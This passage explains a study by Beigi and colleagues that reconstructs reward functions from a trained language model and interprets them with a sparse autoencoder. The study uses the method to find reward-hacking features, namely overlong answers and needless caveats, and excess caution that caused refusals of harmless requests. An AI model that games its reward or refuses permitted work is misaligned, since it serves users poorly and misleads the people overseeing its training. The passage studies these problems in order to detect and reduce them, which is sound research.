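To check the method, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and real rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but the detailed results show it as the maximum.) The reconstructed and real rewards ranked two responses differently in 12% to 16% of cases.

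The researchers then trained the original model again with each reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the model they were trying to reproduce in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. This shows that the reconstruction captures much of what training changed, but the language model may not use anything like this reward to choose its words. A method that learned from the same responses without building a separate reward network reproduced the behaviour slightly better.

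To make the reconstructed reward understandable, Beigi and colleagues split it into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each response by a few active features out of many. They looked for features that contributed unusually heavily to the score in known examples of reward hacking, and had GPT-4o describe the text that activated them. For a model that gave overlong answers, the descriptions included needless caveats and repeated points. Retraining was a stronger check than the descriptions alone. When they penalised the features linked to excessive caution, one model's refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and it still refused harmful requests about as often as before.

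The process needs examples of the bad behaviour to start with, so it may miss forms of reward hacking that nobody has thought of. An explanation based on it can also be wrong because the reconstruction ranks responses wrongly, the autoencoder loses information, or GPT-4o describes a feature badly. An observer who understood the explanation perfectly would still be misled by these errors. Even an accurate reconstruction of how training changed a model's answers wouldn't establish that the model has a stable goal when it acts as an agent.

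Outside an experiment, the explainer can't compare the reconstructed reward function with the real one. Showing behaviour alongside the stated reward helps only if the behaviour could contradict it. Suppose an engineer has lost the delivery robot's settings and reconstructs them from records of trips where the robot took two extra actions to avoid a single mud tile. Any mud penalty above 2 points fits these records. If the program returns 5, the engineer will tell people that the robot would take four extra actions to avoid a mud tile, and every recorded trip will seem to confirm it. If the claim is wrong, a single trip where the robot could have taken a four-action detour would reveal the mistake.
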